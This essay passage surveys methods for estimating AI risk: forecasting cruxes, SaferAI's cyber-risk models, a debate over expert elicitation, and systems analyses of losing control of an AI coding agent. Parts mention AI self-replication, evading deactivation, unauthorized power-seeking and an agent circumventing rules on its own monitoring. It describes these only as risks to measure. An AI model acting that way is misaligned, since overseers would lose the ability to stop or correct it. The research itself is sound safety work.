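Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it more surprising that humans would survive alongside something smarter, since the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction.

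The skeptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted real-world demonstrations. One reader of FRI's summary suggested that this might reflect the positions being defended rather than a difference in temperament, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another reader replied that having to rely on theory doesn't make the theory more reliable, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

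Both points are fair, but neither shows how much weight the argument for AI risk deserves. A useful test would be to ask the same people how far they trust long theoretical arguments on unrelated subjects. If the concerned participants trusted such arguments only when the subject was AI, that would suggest special pleading. FRI lists this as a question for future research.

### The cruxes in late 2026

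Most of the near-term questions have deadlines in 2030, so most "no" answers can't be known before then. This particularly affects the METR question, because most of the convergence expected from it would come from a "no" at the end of 2030.

A "yes" could come earlier, but only if an evaluator concluded that leading models can devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild." A system that copied itself during a test would not be enough if its operators could easily shut it down. One skeptic pointed out that models might have all three abilities "only barely," which would satisfy the wording without being very dangerous.

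One of the skeptics' top five cruxes has a much lower bar. It is whether, after a single instance of power-seeking, developers will try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million. Hacking counts as power-seeking, and so does taking large amounts of computing power without authorization. If a developer stopped a group of AI agents after they had broken into another company's computers, people could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had disabled the system or merely ended one task. A yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate only to 0.2%.

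In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts came closer, but this is weak evidence about who is right about catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, neither group thought that AI solving new mathematical problems would change its estimate much. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would lower theirs slightly.

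McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, once the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether people actually update as they predicted. There are already reasons to doubt that they will. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the project because of growing policy attention. Their answers could also change a lot with more thought. In quick forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two increasingly deadly AI incidents would raise the risk to 37%. In the hour-long version of the question, the median was 17%, below their starting estimate.

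### Disagreements that don't fit a premise

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: when AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The questions about goals and society's response correspond roughly to Carlsmith's premises 3, 4 and 5, which also produced most of the spread in his reviewers' estimates. This is some evidence that his premises identify roughly the questions people disagree about, although they cover timing in much less detail and could all be true without anyone dying.

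They also don't identify what would change a person's mind. The Cottier-Shah map has the same limitation. It can show that two people disagree about whether advanced AI will be an agent, but not which observation would settle the matter. Even an excellent crux can be useless in practice, as Carlsmith's 2021 estimates show. He gives a 13.5% chance that his first four premises are all true, and a 38% chance of catastrophe if they are. By FRI's measure, learning whether all four are true would remove about 56% of his uncertainty. But nobody could rule that out until 2070, and confirmation would come only after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

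Ethical differences may also matter. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast, finds that disagreements about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions rather than morality, and it interprets FRI's study the same way. But FRI's study largely avoided the moral question by defining catastrophe as extinction or collapse. When Good Judgment asked superforecasters whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, their answers split sharply, so at least some of the disagreement about Carlsmith's conclusion is about what would be bad.

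Premise models could show more about why people disagree if respondents also recorded how particular findings would change their estimates. If the same finding would raise one person's probability for premise 3 and lower another's, they disagree about what the finding means, and learning the result could widen the gap between their estimates.

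## Do risk models of specific AI harms avoid these problems?

Recent attempts to quantify AI risk have concentrated on specific harms, mostly cyberattacks, because these are easier to model than the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which has never happened. A model of ransomware can start from records of past attacks and measure harm in dollars, and people can check its forecasts against what happens a year later. These models avoid the vaguest questions in Carlsmith's argument, but they still depend on expert judgment to translate an AI system's test results into an estimate of how much damage people will do with it.

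### The reactor study of 1975

The modelers' favorite precedent is the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). American regulators had long argued that even the worst reactor accident would be harmless to the public because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966, experts recognized that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was sufficiently unlikely, which required probabilities. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and estimated the deaths and damage that could follow.

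An outside review concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had worried about, and in March 1979 the accident at Three Mile Island developed from events of that kind.

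The accident supported the study's ranking of the dangers, though a single accident can't confirm a probability of 1 in 20,000. The commission later adopted a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. The non-profit SaferAI concludes that a first attempt can be useful even if its numbers are poor, because critics can see the assumptions and correct them.

The comparison with AI is limited because nuclear engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed, but nobody has a comparable count of how often an AI system gets a criminal past a particular defense. SaferAI points out in its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), that the commission also uses expert elicitation. AI risk models, however, have to rely on expert judgment much more.

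### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

SaferAI set out a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Attackers range from OC1, amateur hackers, to OC5, the most capable state agencies. In the scenario that SaferAI studied most closely, an OC3 group breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

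The second step is to divide the expected damage into factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In a made-up example, 100 groups that each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, the annual damage would rise about fivefold, to $101 million.

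Murray and colleagues break the probability of success into a chain of stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog that sorts hackers' tactics into 14 categories, such as gaining initial access, obtaining higher privileges and moving through the victim's network. They ask for the probability of each stage given success at the previous one, then multiply the probabilities, as Carlsmith does. Where a stage has alternative techniques, they distinguish attackers who can try all of them from attackers who have to pick one. If two independent techniques work 30% and 40% of the time, an attacker who tries both succeeds 58% of the time, while one who has to choose succeeds at most 40% of the time.

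In the third step, the modelers estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. They use reports from government agencies, police and security companies, and a cybersecurity expert reviews the result. The data are patchy because attackers rarely publicize their failures, and victims may hide an attack or never notice it.

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The modelers considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither tests whether an AI system can deceive people, which phishing depends on.

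The fifth step connects the benchmarks to the factors by asking experts, for example, how likely attackers would be to complete a certain stage if they had an AI system that could solve every Cybench task up to a given difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After a workshop led by superforecasters, they answered again. Ten factors at five levels of difficulty would require 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the modelers skipped stages that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI. The process still took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for this one scenario.

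In the last step, the modelers put the experts' answers into a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert and draws all the factors from that person's ranges. Unlike Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's premises, this keeps a consistently pessimistic expert's answers together. However, the simulation still draws that expert's factors independently once it has fixed the benchmark scores.

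### What the models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. Those systems could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task the modelers used.

The count of seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. They also had human estimates of AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and used language models to estimate it for the other eight.

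The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, where AI appeared to lower the risk. The language models reasoned that the AI tools of the time might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the way the method handles ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it calculates the mean as follows:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

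Suppose the low, most likely and high baseline values are 10, 20 and 150 attackers, which gives a mean of 40. A language model estimates 15, 25 and 35 attackers with AI. The most likely value rises by a quarter, but the mean falls to 25 because the language model gave a much narrower range. Murray and colleagues found this in several scenarios.

The modelers also measured which stages stop attackers most often. A stage's share of the difficulty is the logarithm of its probability of success divided by the logarithm of the whole attack's probability of success. If three stages have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the attack succeeds 10% of the time, and the stages account for 30%, 60% and 10% of the difficulty. In the experts' estimates for small companies, attackers without AI had more difficulty obtaining higher privileges than moving through the network, while attackers with the AI of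 late 2025 had more difficulty moving through the network.

A company could use that result to decide which defenses to strengthen, even if the dollar figures were wrong. Comparisons with the baseline also remove some errors. If the modelers counted only half of the criminal groups both with and without AI, each damage estimate would be half the correct amount, but the ratio between them would be correct. SaferAI hasn't yet checked its models against real incidents, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

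The models could also describe ordinary crime fairly well and still miss most of the expected harm, because that harm may come from rare disasters. A thousand attacks a year at $200,000 each cost $200 million, but one $50 billion attack a century adds an average of $500 million a year. The experts gave ranges for average damage, and such extremes are hard to account for by intuition.

### How good were the estimates?

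The ransomware questions were more concrete than Carlsmith's, but some of the experts' answers were still odd. One expert gave the same estimate for a factor no matter how difficult the tasks the AI could solve. Another apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure only a third of it. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This gap grew as the AI systems in the questions became more capable. Some of this is expected, since probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 100%.

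For the language-model estimates, Murray and colleagues described five imaginary experts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to answer as each of them. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were all 70% lower, total damage would be 37 times smaller. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

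Claude also sometimes predicted less damage from an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the prompt specified that the system could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts' total rose steadily with task difficulty, but they saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give rising numbers.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports errors in the opposite direction. It compares language models with the human panels from SaferAI's pilot study, which had estimated a single factor at different levels of Cybench difficulty. Claude Opus 4.1 put the tasks in the same order as the humans but gave systematically higher estimates, with a typical gap of 12.8 percentage points from one of the panels. The biggest disagreement was about a task called "Unbreakable," for which the language models gave 51% to 61% and the humans 30% to 39%. The human experts had noticed that the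 task took people a long time to solve without being especially difficult. The language models may have treated the long solving time as evidence of difficulty.

Since the errors run in both directions, modelers can't correct them by raising or lowering every answer. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because the systems producing the estimates are the same kind as the systems being assessed. More capable systems might have biases that are hard to detect without independent evidence, and a language model is most useful to a modeler when such evidence is scarce.

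### Should modelers ask for the total directly?

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger objected, in an online exchange with Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, that good answers to narrow questions may still combine into a bad estimate. Roger suggested telling cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI system and asking them how much damage it would cause in a year. He expected this to be more accurate than SaferAI's method, especially when the experts knew more about the system than its benchmark scores. He still wanted the experts to explain their reasoning, with rough models if necessary, so that others could check it.

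Kryś replied that the experts had found narrow questions easier to think about, and that it was easier to reach agreement on them. He also cited an elicitation textbook that refers to several older studies favoring splitting up a quantity. MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment gives him some support, because splitting helped most with large, very uncertain numbers, and annual cyber damage is such a number. But Kryś was unsure whether the older studies apply to this kind of model, or whether the benefit of better answers is lost when the modelers combine them.

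He also argued that a total doesn't show where the risk arises. Two experts might both forecast $100 million of damage, one because AI will bring in new criminals and the other because it will make existing ones more successful. A government would respond to the first by making it harder for amateurs to misuse AI, and to the second by helping companies improve their defenses.

Roger was not persuaded by the point about agreement. He wrote that experts who agree about every stage but disagree about the total must disagree about how the stages fit together. SaferAI chose that structure itself, so he argued that its model would hide the experts' main disagreement. Kryś answered that experts who give different totals may be imagining different scenarios, and that narrow questions help them imagine the same one. He conceded that it might be useful to average over their different interpretations,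 and said SaferAI hadn't tested this.

Roger also thought the model omitted several effects, each of which could greatly change the answer. Profitable attacks attract more attackers. Companies that lose money spend more on defense, and the easiest targets run out. Governments may step in if damage is about to become very large, and developers can use the same AI systems to find and fix flaws in their software.

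The earlier made-up numbers show how much this could matter. If AI raises the attackers' success rate from 2% to 4%, damage doubles from $20 million to $40 million. If the profits then attract three times as many attackers, damage reaches $120 million. But if companies add defenses that cut the success rate to 1%, damage falls to $30 million, even with three times as many attackers.

An expert can allow for some of these effects when estimating the number of attackers, but the model itself does not link that number to profits. It also keeps defenses fixed as AI improves. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's capabilities, so the models cannot be used to estimate how much damage an AI company's safeguards would prevent.

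Kryś agreed that the static model was probably the approach's biggest drawback, and acknowledged that the model treats its factors as independent. A copula could link the frequency of attacks to the damage they cause, but experts would have to estimate the strength of that link, and a bad estimate might do more harm than good.

Roger's objections weaken the dollar totals more than the comparisons between stages, although a strong reaction from defenders could change the comparisons too. Researchers could test his main claim by asking one group of experts for the total and another for the factors, then comparing both with the next year's losses, but they could not test Carlsmith's conclusion this way. Kryś would like to use direct estimates to calibrate the detailed model, but SaferAI has not had the time or money to do so.

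### A Bayesian network for setting thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds for when a system would pose too great a cyber risk, but most describe them in words. Microsoft's framework, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low to medium skills. People can interpret this phrase differently, as they do Carlsmith's "much harder." One threshold set by Magic, another AI company, is more precise. A system meets it by making new vulnerabilities at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover.

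In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to set measurable thresholds. Using phishing as an example, they look at how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of victims, the automation of attacks and the number of people attackers can reach, as well as how defenders can use AI against phishing. They aim for a probability that could trigger a specific response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment, but they don't propose a definitive threshold.

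| | SaferAI's models | The threshold proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What it represents | One type of attack, stage by stage | The wider system of attackers, AI capabilities and defenses |
| Main result | Expected annual damage in dollars | Probability that the risk has crossed a threshold |
| Defenses | Fixed | Included as nodes |
| Evidence | Mainly two benchmarks and expert estimates | Benchmarks, security tests, incidents and expert estimates |

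SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but a simplified one. It can calculate the probability that an attack succeeds, but not, for example, how success at one stage changes the probability of success at any other. A fuller network can make such calculations and update its estimates with new evidence.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system has crossed the threshold for phishing. A security test gives a worrying result 60% of the time for systems that have crossed it and 20% of the time for systems that haven't. After such a result, the probability rises to 43%:

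(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.43

If the rule requires an audit at 40%, the regulator has to order one. But if the regulator had started from 10%, the same test result would have raised the probability only to 25%. So even with a precise rule, whether an audit is required depends on a judgment somebody made before the test.

Including defenses improves on a model that keeps them fixed. But to show attackers and defenders reacting to each other, the model would need a new set of nodes for each month or year, and experts might have to supply even more numbers than they did for SaferAI.

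### Why loss of control is different

SaferAI's method measures how much AI adds to an existing risk, so it works poorly for risks with no history. If amateurs currently never attack uranium plants, the baseline is zero, and no ratio can express the increase. Loss of control has the same problem. In 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* listed loss of control among the risks the method was designed to cover. Kryś later said SaferAI was taking a very different, more qualitative approach to it.

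He also co-wrote *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026), which explains why. They write that quantitative modeling breaks down at every stage. There is no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK to divide loss of control into standard steps, no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and no mature test of whether an AI system is inclined to act against its operators. They also rejected fault trees and event trees because these are usually used to find a part that fails or an event that starts the accident, and a gradual loss of control may have neither.

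Instead, they examine an AI coding agent at work inside a typical AI company. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. They use three methods designed for systems in which accidents can happen even though every part works as intended:

- **Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA)** examines a plan for controlling a system and looks for missing responsibilities or feedback.
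- **Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** asks how each control action could cause harm, for instance because someone takes it too late.
- **The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)** looks at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to create danger.

The first analysis found about 50 gaps or possible weaknesses in the controls that AI companies and regulations describe in public. Public documents don't specify who is responsible for several important tasks, including assessing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents, and deciding to pause or restrict a system. They name someone who can expand an AI system's use within the company, but no one with the matching power to reduce it.

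The other two analyses covered delays and gradual change. If monitoring takes 30 minutes to flag a problem and an AI agent needs five to finish a harmful change, even a correct order to stop comes too late. Safeguards can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove them. For example, a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless changes may check the next one less carefully.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so a responsibility they identified as missing may exist inside a company that hasn't disclosed it. They also say other analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same material. They list things to check and fix but don't estimate which matter most. Losing control of a company's software is a much smaller event than the permanent disempowerment in Carlsmith's premise 5, though it could be a step toward that outcome.

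Qualitative analysis can still support firm rules. Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. They want the same for AI, but this is difficult because developers can't inspect the internal logic of current AI systems as they would a blueprint. A company could require an AI agent to get human approval before changing its own monitoring software, even if the company hasn't estimated the chance of disaster. The company would still need evidence that the agent couldn't get around the rule.

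### Open problems from the 2026 workshop

In a September 2026 workshop paper that draws on a meeting of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues discuss how quickly dependencies multiply as a model adds factors. Five factors have 10 possible pairwise correlations, while ten have 45. Most current models assume that all of these correlations are zero, which is unlikely for AI because a system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping it avoid detection. Adding detail can therefore make a model less reliable if experts have to guess how all the details are related.

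Nine scenarios also can't cover every cyberattack, so participants thought many current models may give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a system is safe. Omissions are harder to spot in models of biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, because those areas lack a shared catalog of attack stages like the one in cybersecurity.

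The baseline will also become harder to measure. As criminals use AI for more of their work, researchers will have fewer recent attacks carried out without AI for comparison. They may have to run experiments in which only some people have access to an AI system. The participants saw such experiments as a way to check individual parts of a model. If the experts predict that AI will double novices' success at one stage and an experiment finds no effect, the modelers can correct that stage without waiting for a disaster. But an experiment with novices can't show what a state's best hackers would do.

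Many participants expected researchers to need several models of the same risk. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, and a policymaker could act on that. Such agreement is reassuring only if the models are reasonably independent, because two models that use the same benchmarks and the same nine experts could easily contain the same mistake.

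The participants also favored updating the models whenever something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new type of attack, and not only on fixed dates. They disagreed less about auditing, and held that an organization that helps a developer build its model should not later audit it. Some wanted a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to compare independent models. They also warned that governments had put political pressure on the climate panel, and that AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to understate their risks.
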